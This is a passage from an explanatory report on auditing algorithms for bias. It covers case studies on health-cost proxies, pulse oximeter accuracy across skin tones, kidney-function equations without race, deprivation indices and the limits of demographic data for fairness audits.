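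In the Adult data, the audit flagged 8.0% of decisions. Successes that would have become rejections made up 7.1% of all decisions, and rejections that would have become successes made up only 0.9%. Reversing every flagged decision would have raised the ratio of women's to men's success rates from 0.078 to 0.449, but it would also have cut the share of all candidates who advanced from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Much of the apparent improvement would have come from rejecting people. Barach recommends having reviewers check flagged cases instead of reversing them automatically. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the wrongly rejected candidates, compared with 6% if they picked cases by group.

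In the COMPAS data, changing the race label barely altered the scores, yet the rate of favourable decisions was 27 percentage points lower for Black defendants than for White ones. Reversing the flagged decisions raised the ratio between the two rates only from 0.645 to 0.703. Most of the gap must therefore come from the model's other inputs, such as age, the charge and the number of previous offences. Part of it could be systemic discrimination in Bohren, Hull and Imas's sense, for instance if police recorded more offences for Black people than for White people who behaved the same way. Re-scoring can't test that, because it leaves each person's criminal record unchanged.

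## Observational studies of medical systems and census data

Re-scoring can't reveal bias that is already in a person's record, but researchers can sometimes find it by comparing the record with a separate measurement, such as a blood test. Much of this work comes from medicine, where hospitals often have several measures of the same patient's health. Researchers often find a disparity using one variable and explain it using another, so these studies are a practical test of whether auditors could have started with the variable that explains it.

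### Health costs as a stand-in for health

Many US hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. They choose the patients using commercial software, and industry estimates suggest that software of this kind scores about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

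At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

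The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had fewer operations and saw fewer specialists, though they had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

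A comparison by race exposed this gap, which arose because the algorithm was trained to predict costs. An auditor who had racial labels but compared the scores only with costs would have found almost no disparity. In principle, someone could have discovered the flaw without racial labels by checking whether patients who are poor or live far from a hospital cost the same as other equally ill patients. But illness and cost are closely correlated overall, so few people had reason to check. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

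The repair did not need race as an input either. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models without it. Among patients with the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% were Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label than the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known in advance.

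Doctors did little to correct the bias in the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, though Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias.

Later work has focused on the label. A summary by NIHCM, a US health-research foundation, says that adding predicted chronic illnesses to the model cut the racial bias by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for choosing between possible labels using only 1,024 patients. The method compares Black and White patients, so a hospital would still need to record race to find a better label.

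It is still unclear why Black patients cost less. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, or Black patients may trust the health system less. An audit by neighbourhood deprivation could detect the barriers linked to poverty but might miss differences in treatment or trust.

### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

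Black Americans with arthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Researchers had often attributed this to causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson, working with Obermeyer and others, tested whether the usual way of grading X-rays misses some of the damage.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, on a scale where the standard deviation was 16.2. Adjusting for the standard grade, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations, only reduced the gap to 9.7 points. Pierson's team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported. Among 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not in the training data, adjusting for the network's score reduced the gap to 6.1 points. The standard grade therefore accounted for 9% of the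 racial gap and the network's score for 43%.

Because the measure of damage was coarse, a problem in the knee looked like a problem elsewhere in the patient's life. A similar error occurred in the two-area example when the areas were too large, and a difference between neighbourhoods looked like unequal treatment by doctors. The network also predicted pain better than the standard grade within racial groups, so it was not simply guessing patients' race from the X-rays.

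The team could have built the network without noticing a racial gap, because the network learned from patients' reports of pain. An audit by income might have prompted the same work, since it would have found a gap of 4.2 points. The standard grade explained 16% of that gap and the network explained 32%. But the researchers needed to know patients' race to discover how much the racial makeup of the training data mattered. When they removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did. That figure averaged 4.9 with training sets of the same size that included Black patients.

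The difference might affect who gets a knee replacement. If surgeons considered only patients with both severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify under the standard grade and 22% under the network's score. This is speculative, because the researchers had no data on how surgeons decide. They also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network responds to. The remaining 57% of the gap might come from stress or other causes outside the knee, or from damage that the network can't detect in an X-ray.

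### From race to skin pigmentation in oximeters

The cause is easier to identify when it is physical. A pulse oximeter shines two wavelengths of light through a fingertip and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light the tissue absorbs. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. Roy and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues that compared oximeter readings with blood samples at two American hospitals. Oximeters showed at least 92% when the true level was below 88% three times as often among Black patients.

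Skin pigmentation was a plausible cause of the error even without that comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended tests on diverse skin tones in 2013, but the recommendation was voluntary. According to Sleep Review, a trade magazine, researchers who searched the agency's summaries of approved oximeters found that only 25% of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. The racial comparison was still valuable because it showed how often the error could hide dangerously low oxygen in real patients.

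In *EXAKT*, a large British study, researchers measured pigmentation directly. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given people to use at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with blood samples taken at the same time. An instrument measured the colour of the back of each patient's hand, and the researchers converted the result to an individual typology angle:

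ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*),

where L* is lightness and b* is how yellow the skin is. With b* at 15, for instance, skin with a lightness of 65 has an angle of 45° and skin with a lightness of 35 has an angle of −45°. A higher angle means lighter skin.

Depending on the model, oximeters gave average readings 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin (an angle of −44°) than for patients with light skin (46°). This difference matters because the home scheme told people to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, 7.6% to 62.2% of readings were above 94% for darker skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. Patients with lighter skin had more false alarms.

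A small shift in a device's average reading can greatly change the share of readings above a nearby cut-off. Suppose a device reads 93% on average when the true level is 92%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 31% of its readings will be above a cut-off of 94%. If darker skin raises the average reading by 1.5 points, about 60% will be above it.

Ethnicity was a poor guide to skin tone in this sample. The instrument classified 455 patients as having brown or dark skin, but hospital records listed only 177 patients as Black. Even if the 166 patients with no recorded ethnicity were all Black, at least 112 patients with brown or dark skin belonged to other groups. Only 111 patients had light or very light skin, so at least 121 of the 232 White patients fell into a darker category. Sun exposure on the back of the hand may partly explain this. These totals give only a minimum for the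 mismatch. The researchers had also deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a random sample would contain.

An auditor of oximeters should therefore group patients by measured skin pigmentation instead of race. But if nurses respond more slowly to a low reading from a Black patient, an audit of the device by skin tone will not detect the delay. Martin and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples and did not examine the care that patients received afterwards.

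Other evidence supports pigmentation as the cause. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) found that pigmented skin weakened the pulse oximeter's response to changes in oxygen. Doctors' attitudes and patients' access to care can't explain that result. In Brazil, Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, also set out to test accuracy against skin pigmentation instead of race.

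Some of this research still compares racial groups. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) described a study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Doctors often use falls in oxygen to judge how severe sleep apnoea is. When the researchers defined breathing events by airflow, oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer of them in Black than in White participants. The pig experiment suggests a reason, since a device that responds weakly will record a smaller fall. But other differences between the groups, such as age or weight, might also affect how far oxygen falls. Measuring participants' skin tone would help to separate these explanations.

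### New tests for oximeters

In January 2025 the FDA proposed more demanding tests in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The proposal would raise the number of people in a company's test from 10 to 150 and the share with dark skin from 15% to 25%, according to Medical Brief. At least 30% of the measurements would come from people with dark skin. The FDA still marked the document as a draft on its website in April 2026, and the recommendations are not binding.

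Companies would divide participants into three groups by skin tone, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA wants them to use both the typology angle, which is measured with an instrument, and the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades that a person compares with the participant's skin. The instrument is a useful check on the chart because people's judgements of skin tone can depend on what race someone appears to be. A device that performs comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement on its label.

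Manufacturers already advertise this kind of accuracy. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that in July 2026 the FDA cleared a Philips sensor with an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This figure is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference from the reference measurement, so it doesn't show whether readings were too high or too low. A device that always read 1.5 points too high on dark skin and 1.5 points too low on light skin would have the same score for both groups, but it would miss low oxygen only in patients with dark skin. Buyers would also need to see the average error for each skin-tone group, including its direction.

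### Women of one race in different neighbourhoods

Comparing demographic groups doesn't reveal differences within them. Tang and colleagues linked 2023 California census records to the ADI and looked only at African American women. The women's median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived, a twofold difference that an auditor would miss by treating African American women as one category.

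The comparison is partly circular, because the ADI includes income and people with low incomes have less choice about where to live. The figures are good evidence that African American women live in very different circumstances, but they don't show that deprived areas reduce women's earnings.

Tang and colleagues' data on breast cancer screening avoid the circularity, because the ADI doesn't include screening. The data consist of about 54,000 mammogram records from 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, an American hospital network, between 2012 and 2022. White women in the most deprived quarter of the ADI's range had their first screening on average more than three years later than White women in the least deprived quarter, and the difference in medians was nearly five years. The network gives the same screening advice everywhere, so different guidelines can't explain the delay.

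Comparing the women by deprivation revealed this gap, which a comparison between races could not have found because all the women were White. The analysis does not explain the gap. Tang and colleagues mention transport and access to care as possible causes, but they did not measure how far each woman lived from a clinic or whether she had a car. The records may also misstate when some women were first screened. They contain an average of 1.2 mammograms per patient over a decade, so some women probably had earlier ones elsewhere. If that was more common in deprived areas, part of the gap would be due to errors in the records.

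The researchers then simulated what earlier screening might achieve. They created 100,000 imaginary women in a rich region and 100,000 in a poor one, and used national cancer rates to decide whether and when each developed breast cancer. They gave 10,000 of the women in the poor region a first screening, at ages drawn from the real records. A cancer counted as detected early if the woman's first screening came no later than the cancer. There were 1,367 early detections when the screening ages came from women in poor areas, and 1,461, about 7% more, when they came from women in rich areas.

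The rise is unsurprising, because an earlier first screening can only help a woman meet this definition. A woman first screened at 45 who developed cancer at 80 would count as a case of early detection, on the assumption that she was screened regularly in between. The simulation is useful as a rough estimate of how much the delay might matter. Tang and colleagues say they do not intend it as a causal claim about structural barriers, and that real cancer rates also depend on factors such as genes.

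### Opposite effects in intensive care

The raw gap between groups can be small even when the problems behind it are large. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) studied deaths among intensive-care patients in Australia and at a hospital in Boston. The Australian data covered more than a million patients, including 38,736 Indigenous patients, and the Boston data covered 38,844, including 4,640 African American patients.

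They split each gap into confounded, indirect and direct parts, using Plečko and Bareinboim's method. In the table, a positive number means that a higher share of the majority group died.

| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex, plus socioeconomic status in Australia | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Chronic illness, reason for admission and severity | −2.7 | −1.3 |
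| Direct part | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total gap | −0.4 | +0.8 |

In the totals, minority patients appear to have done slightly worse in Australia and slightly better in Boston, but each part of the total has the same sign in both places. Minority patients arrived younger, by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which improved their chances. They also arrived in worse chronic health and more often as emergencies, which reduced their chances. An auditor who saw only the Boston total might have concluded that African American patients needed no attention.

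The direct effect is the most surprising, because patients from the minority group were more likely to survive than other patients with similar recorded characteristics. Plečko and colleagues think this may reflect poor access to family doctors, since people without one may end up in intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment would have prevented.

For example, suppose that ten people in each of two towns become critically ill from causes no doctor could have prevented, and three of the ten die. One town has too few doctors, so ten more people there end up in intensive care with infections that early treatment would have stopped, and one of them dies. That town's death rate in intensive care is 20%, compared with 30% in the other town, even though it has more deaths. If hospital records don't fully capture how much milder the extra cases were, living in the town with too few doctors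 will seem to protect patients from dying.

Admission figures fit this explanation. Indigenous Australians were 2.8 times as likely as other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to do so after planned surgery. They were also more likely to return to intensive care. But the researchers had no direct measure of access to a family doctor. A survey of doctors' waiting lists could have identified poor access without recording ethnicity, but it would not have revealed that the survival figures were misleading. Plečko and colleagues propose to monitor Indigenous people's excess use of intensive care in each area, which requires data on both ethnicity and location.

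### Social measures that fit one group better than another

Auditors who already have racial labels can check whether a comparison by area gives the same result as a comparison by race. Wang, Weiner and colleagues did this with 10.6 million hospital stays in Maryland and Florida in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024). They tested several models that predict which patients will need to return to hospital within 30 days, both by race and by the typical income of the patient's zip code.

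The comparisons by race and by income gave similar results. In Maryland, a common score called the LACE index predicted that 18.6% of Black patients would be readmitted, but only 12.8% were. For White patients, it predicted 12.9%, and 11.1% were readmitted. In low-income zip codes, the predicted rate was 17.6% and the actual rate was 12.7%, compared with 12.9% and 10.6% elsewhere. Across the models, false alarms were more common among Black and low-income patients, and missed readmissions were more common among White and higher-income patients.

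A patient who needed to return to hospital but could not get there counts as a false alarm, so false alarms among disadvantaged patients don't necessarily mean that the models send them more help than they need. Readmission may be a misleading measure of need for some patients, as cost was in Obermeyer and colleagues' data. Comparing patients by race or income can't distinguish unneeded help from unmet need. Wang and colleagues conclude that such comparisons are useful for detecting unequal performance but can't identify its mechanism.

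A social measure may describe one racial group more accurately than another, so similar results don't mean that race and income are interchangeable. Researchers who lack data on a family's circumstances often rely on its health insurance or on a deprivation index for its area, and some US health programmes use one such index, the ADI, when setting payments. *Racial Fairness of Individual- and Community-Level Proxies of Socioeconomic Status* (Makkad, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used data on nearly 1.26 million births in Ohio to compare insurance and a different deprivation index with the education of the parent who gave birth. It counted a family as low-status if that parent had less than 12 years of schooling.

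| Children whom the measure classified correctly | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Low-status children, by deprivation index | 81.1% | 53.7% |
| Other children, by deprivation index | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Low-status children, by insurance | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Other children, by insurance | 27.0% | 67.0% |

The index misclassified about 60% of Black children from better-educated families as low-status, compared with 19% of White children from such families. It also missed nearly half of the low-status White children. Black families tended to live in more deprived areas regardless of education. The typical Black child of a parent educated beyond high school lived in an area as deprived as that of the typical White child whose parent had not finished high school.

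These are errors only if someone uses the index to describe a family. A child of graduates who lives beside a polluting factory breathes the same air as the neighbours, so an auditor interested in air quality would be right to group them together. Schooling is also a crude standard, since it ignores income and wealth. But an auditor who treats area deprivation as a measure of family poverty will put many better-off Black children in the poor group. If an algorithm then makes more mistakes about Black children, some of those mistakes will look like an effect of poverty. Makkad and colleagues needed each child's race to discover the unequal accuracy.

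### Groups hidden inside racial categories

Racial categories can also be too broad. American hospitals usually record both Indian and Chinese patients as Asian, although diabetes is nearly twice as common among the Indian patients. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department, where patients could choose more specific labels, to test five risk scores on four broad groups and on 26 narrower ones.

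Performance often varied more within the broad groups than between them. The hospital counts Brazilian patients as White, but models trained on its data performed worse for them than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes: admission to hospital, critical illness and a return visit within 72 hours. An audit by broad category would have averaged the Brazilian patients' results with those of more than 120,000 other White patients.

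Some of these differences may have little to do with how well a model distinguishes sicker patients from healthier ones. For predictions of hospital admission, every broad group contained at least one narrower group with a significantly different rate of false alarms, but the model's ability to rank patients by risk differed significantly between narrower groups only among Black patients. Error rates also depend on how many patients have risks near the cut-off, as in the diabetes example at the beginning. The narrower groups differed in their symptoms, in how often they had each outcome and in how symptoms were related to outcomes. Movva and colleagues think social conditions probably contributed, but did not identify which ones.

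They propose collecting more detailed racial data, which is the opposite of removing race from audits. More detail may help researchers find better mechanism variables, since people from one country may share a language or a common reason for arriving late at hospital. But finer categories leave fewer visits in each group. The data include 779 visits by Cuban patients. If about 3% of them led to a return visit within 72 hours, as in the sample overall, any estimate of how often a model misses these cases would be based on about 23 visits.

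Adding social variables creates the same difficulty. Roy and colleagues included 12 social conditions in their July 2026 KAISEN audit, and the raw size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often the audit flagged it as statistically significant (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers divided each gap by the smallest one the audit could have detected. An audit may therefore flag a modest gap between large groups and miss a bigger one that affects a small group. All the patients in the study are synthetic, so it is evidence about auditing methods and not about which social conditions harm real people.

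### Causes and people missing from the records

More data would not remove every doubt about these explanations. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, point out that establishing from observational data whether a decision was fair in the causal sense requires assumptions that the data can't verify. For example, white women in deprived parts of OSF HealthCare's region might start screening late because the clinic is far away, they can't leave work, or they have had bad experiences with doctors. Any of these reasons could produce the same recorded starting ages.

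Records also omit undiagnosed illness. Paulus and Kent give the example of thyroid and breast cancer, which doctors diagnose more often in wealthy communities partly because they screen for them more there. A model trained on those diagnoses could direct even more screening to the same communities, where doctors would then find more cancer. Sorting the records by deprivation instead of race would not help, because undiagnosed cancers are missing either way.

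Experiments can answer some of these questions. In one trial cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Some of the difference in care therefore depends on who the doctor is, which hospital cost records could not have established. Tang and colleagues cite a randomised housing experiment in which moving improved people's physical health. This is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor areas because the experiment assigned help with moving at random. But it measured the benefit of leaving a neighbourhood, so a city would have to test separately whether a new clinic would help the people who stay.

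## Data, law and institutions that changed their variables

Researchers can sometimes fill gaps in medical records with a blood test or a randomised trial, but most auditors have to use the data a company or public agency already holds, which often doesn't include race.

### What auditors can obtain

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or related law and policy for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). Almost all described access to demographic data as a serious obstacle. Nearly every company that collected its own data knew people's gender and age, but few knew their race, except in employment, healthcare and parts of finance. A social media product manager said people asked "Where's race?" after every assessment.

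EU data-protection law treats race as a special category of data with extra protection, and many companies, including American ones, avoid the legal risk by not collecting it. Lawyers also worry that if a company finds a disparity and fails to fix it, the company will have produced evidence against itself. Some managers expect users to react badly if a company they already distrust asks whether they are Black or White.

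US lenders face opposite rules for different products. The law requires them to record the race of mortgage applicants but almost forbids it for other kinds of credit. For those, they often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and an area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its White residents. Multiplying the surname and area percentages for each group gives a ratio of 8 to 3, so the method estimates a 73% chance that someone with that surname in that area is Black. White residents of mostly Black areas therefore count partly as Black, and an auditor who uses the estimates may mistake a penalty based on area for one based on race.

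The lenders' compliance teams keep these estimates from the engineers, partly so that nobody can design a model to get around the test. As a result, the engineers may never learn whom their models harm.

### Two audits with missing labels

Anterior, an American company, sells software that helps health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment a doctor has requested. The software either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), by company employees Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, compares the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The researchers could find the patient's sex in 6,505 cases but race in only 920.

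The software's results differed from the nurses' in 6.7% of cases for non-White patients and 7.3% for White patients. With so few cases, the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, the smallest the team had decided in advance would matter, so the researchers rightly call the result for race inconclusive. Five points is also a loose limit when the software is wrong about 6% of the time, because the software could pass even if one group's error rate were nearly twice another's.

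The team also used insurance as a rough measure of social position, counting Medicaid and marketplace plans as low and employers' plans as high. The two groups' error rates differed by only 0.1 points. The measure was available for 1,929 cases, about twice as many as race, but that was only 27% of the total, partly because the team had to leave out everyone on Medicare. Insurance can also be misleading. In the Ohio birth records described earlier, it correctly classified only 27% of the Black children whose parents had more schooling.

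*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a service run by the city of Barcelona that finds candidates for employers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. Gender was missing from 24.0% of the records and country of origin from 14.5%.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sorting the vacancies by salary revealed a gap in shortlisting. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the service shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786, while for lower-paid jobs there was no gap.

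The missing records probably don't explain this. If a quarter of the records in that salary band also lacked gender, and half of those belonged to women, the 2-point gap would disappear only if the service had shortlisted the unlabelled women about 6 points more often than the unlabelled men. The lack of data on causes is a bigger problem. The records contained nothing about candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, nobody had kept the search terms staff used, and the supplier did not disclose how its software ranked people. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not tell whether the gap came from the candidates, the software or the staff.

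Auditors can also overestimate the effect of missing demographic labels. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits on US census data to choose among several methods for making a model fairer. Hiding demographic labels from those methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with all the labels changed it in 53.8%, partly because each run drew a different sample. Tomar recommends publishing both figures. The experiment used the full labels to measure the results, so it provides no evidence that an auditor can measure a racial gap without them.

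### Whether causes are easier to record

Some mechanism variables are much easier to obtain than race. Most of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed had access to data on region, which EU law doesn't treat as a special category. A parcel company already has its customers' addresses and can use them to look up how deprived each neighbourhood is. Other variables are harder to obtain, as skills and experience were in the Barcelona audit. Few employers know how far an applicant lives from a good school, and few lenders know which dialect a borrower speaks.

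Companies sometimes use a rough substitute for data they lack, such as a customer's subscription tier in place of income. The practitioners who did this were careful not to equate tier with income, and they treated a large gap between tiers as a reason to investigate further.

Addresses also carry a privacy risk. They identify a household, and lenders combine them with surnames to estimate race, so a company that collects addresses to avoid recording race has most of what it needs to guess it. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) gives a more serious example, in which country of birth, language and contact lists can help someone infer whether a person has legal immigration status. In the United States, that inference can lead to detention and deportation. Doh and colleagues recommend language and nationality as alternatives to race, but for some people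 a record of these is more dangerous than a record of race.

An auditor can reduce the risk by converting each address to a deprivation band and then deleting the address. Bands based on large areas reveal less about individuals, but they hide small pockets of poverty, like the estate of 5,000 people in the earlier example.

Causes can also be studied without personal data. One consultant whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed drew causal graphs with a client's staff and outside specialists to show where discrimination might enter the system. A company can use such graphs to decide what to check, but finding out whether the suspected discrimination is happening still requires data.

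### Kidney function without race

Several institutions have replaced a demographic category with a measured variable that is closer to a cause. The changes were to rules for making decisions about people, not to audits, but they show how well such a variable can substitute for a category.

Kidney medicine has the most detailed evidence. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. In American studies, Black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same measured GFR. Older equations therefore raised the estimate for Black patients, by about 16% according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based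 Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025).

That adjustment could delay a transplant. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can build up waiting time once their GFR is 20 or lower. An estimate of 18 would qualify, but raising it by 16% gives 20.9. A Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex as a qualifying White patient would therefore have had to wait until their kidneys got worse to start building up time.

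In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for a replacement for race using data from 1,248 patients with kidney disease whose GFR had been measured directly. Without race, the creatinine equation underestimated GFR in Black patients by a median of 4 units, and only 31% of its estimates for them were within 10% of the measured value, compared with 42% when race was included.

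They first tried genetic ancestry, which worked as well as race but doesn't explain what raises creatinine. The similar performance is unsurprising, because the median share of African ancestry was 83% among Black participants and 0.2% among the others, so the two variables sorted people in almost the same way.

Doctors had often attributed the racial difference to muscle mass, because muscle produces creatinine. The researchers next measured height, fat-free mass, the creatinine in patients' urine and other traits that might be the cause. For the same creatinine, age and sex, Black patients' GFR was 12.8% higher than other patients'. Adjusting for the best combination of these traits reduced the difference to 8.7%, so even detailed measurements of the supposed cause accounted for only about a third of it.

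Finally, they replaced creatinine with cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter from the blood. At the same measured GFR, Black and non-Black patients' cystatin C levels differed by just 0.03%. An equation using cystatin C, age and sex was about as accurate for Black patients as the creatinine equation with race. Cystatin C solves the problem because it is a better measurement, much as predicting illness instead of cost improved the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. It doesn't explain why creatinine levels differ.

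### An equation that moved the error

The equation that American kidney organisations recommended in 2021 still uses creatinine. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, used data from 4,050 people to test two ways of removing race from the estimate. One was to delete the adjustment for Black patients from the old equation. The other was to fit a new equation to everyone's data without using race, and this produced the recommended equation.

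| Creatinine equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Old, with the adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| New, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The new equation splits the error between the groups instead of leaving it all with Black patients, but the difference between the groups is just as large. The split depends on who was in the original data. Giving Black participants more weight changed each group's error but not the difference between them. The new creatinine equation therefore captured none of what the race term had captured.

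Adding cystatin C to creatinine made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between groups. In *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024) combined results from several studies and found that equations using cystatin C alone were off by an average of only 0.5 units for Black patients and 0.1 for others. Inker and colleagues found, however, that cystatin C alone was less reliable for individual patients than the two markers together. None of the 12 studies in Yan and colleagues' review had measured patients' social conditions, so they couldn't show whether poverty or diet contributed to the difference in creatinine.

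KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions giving up race-based tools. But *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new kidney equation unevenly.

### Giving back lost waiting time

Changing the equation did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant list, lets hospitals recalculate when a patient would first have qualified. OPTN's *Waiting Time Modifications for Candidates Affected by Race Inclusive eGFR Calculations* limits this to Black patients who joined the list before the new rule took effect in July 2022. OPTN had to use race to repair the harm because the old equation had harmed people according to their race.

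HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports on a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, in which 21,119 patients were credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years, from January 2023 to June 2025. The policy was associated with about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients, according to the American Kidney Fund. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes in the same period may have contributed to the increase.

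Patients needed old laboratory results to prove that they would have qualified earlier. At the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible for a correction, but 104 lacked these records and only 109 received extra time. People who had rarely seen a doctor may have been the least likely to have the records. If so, a remedy for a racial disparity depended on access to care, and an audit that recorded both race and access could show which patients were not receiving the correction.

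Removing race can also help and harm the same group. In 2023, lung specialists in Europe and the United States endorsed equations that use one average for everyone instead of expecting lower lung function in some racial groups. Horsfall and colleagues describe estimates that this would double the number of Black adults eligible for disability payments. It could also disqualify more Black applicants from jobs such as firefighting. In hypothetical cases, American surgeons would refer 53% of Black patients for lung cancer surgery under the new equations, down from 79%. A lower score helps patients applying for a benefit but hurts those who have to prove they are fit, so an auditor needs to examine each use separately.

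### Neighbourhood deprivation in Medicare payments

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has used the ADI to adjust payments. One of its payment experiments, ACO REACH, gives groups of doctors and hospitals a spending target for their patients. Targets based on past spending can be too low for people who have had trouble getting care, for the same reason that predicted costs underestimated how ill Black patients were.

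In 2023 the programme scored each patient by the ADI percentile of their neighbourhood and added 25 points if they also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It raised the target by $30 a month for patients in the top tenth of scores and lowered it by $6 for those in the bottom half, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The Area Deprivation Index (ADI) combines 17 census measures, including income, education, unemployment and housing. In 2023 Edward Hannan and colleagues argued in *Health Affairs* that home values dominate the version Medicare uses because its makers did not put the measures on a common scale before combining them. They said this makes poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities look well off.

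For example, suppose a simplified index adds the poverty rate in percentage points and subtracts the typical home value in thousands of dollars. One neighbourhood has 40% poverty and homes worth $800,000, and another has 10% poverty and homes worth $150,000. The first scores 30 points higher than the second for poverty but 650 points lower for home values, so it looks far less deprived. Dividing each measure by its standard deviation, say 10 points for poverty and $300,000 for homes, reverses the ranking. The first neighbourhood is then 3 units worse on poverty and only about 2.2 units better on home values, so it ranks as more deprived.

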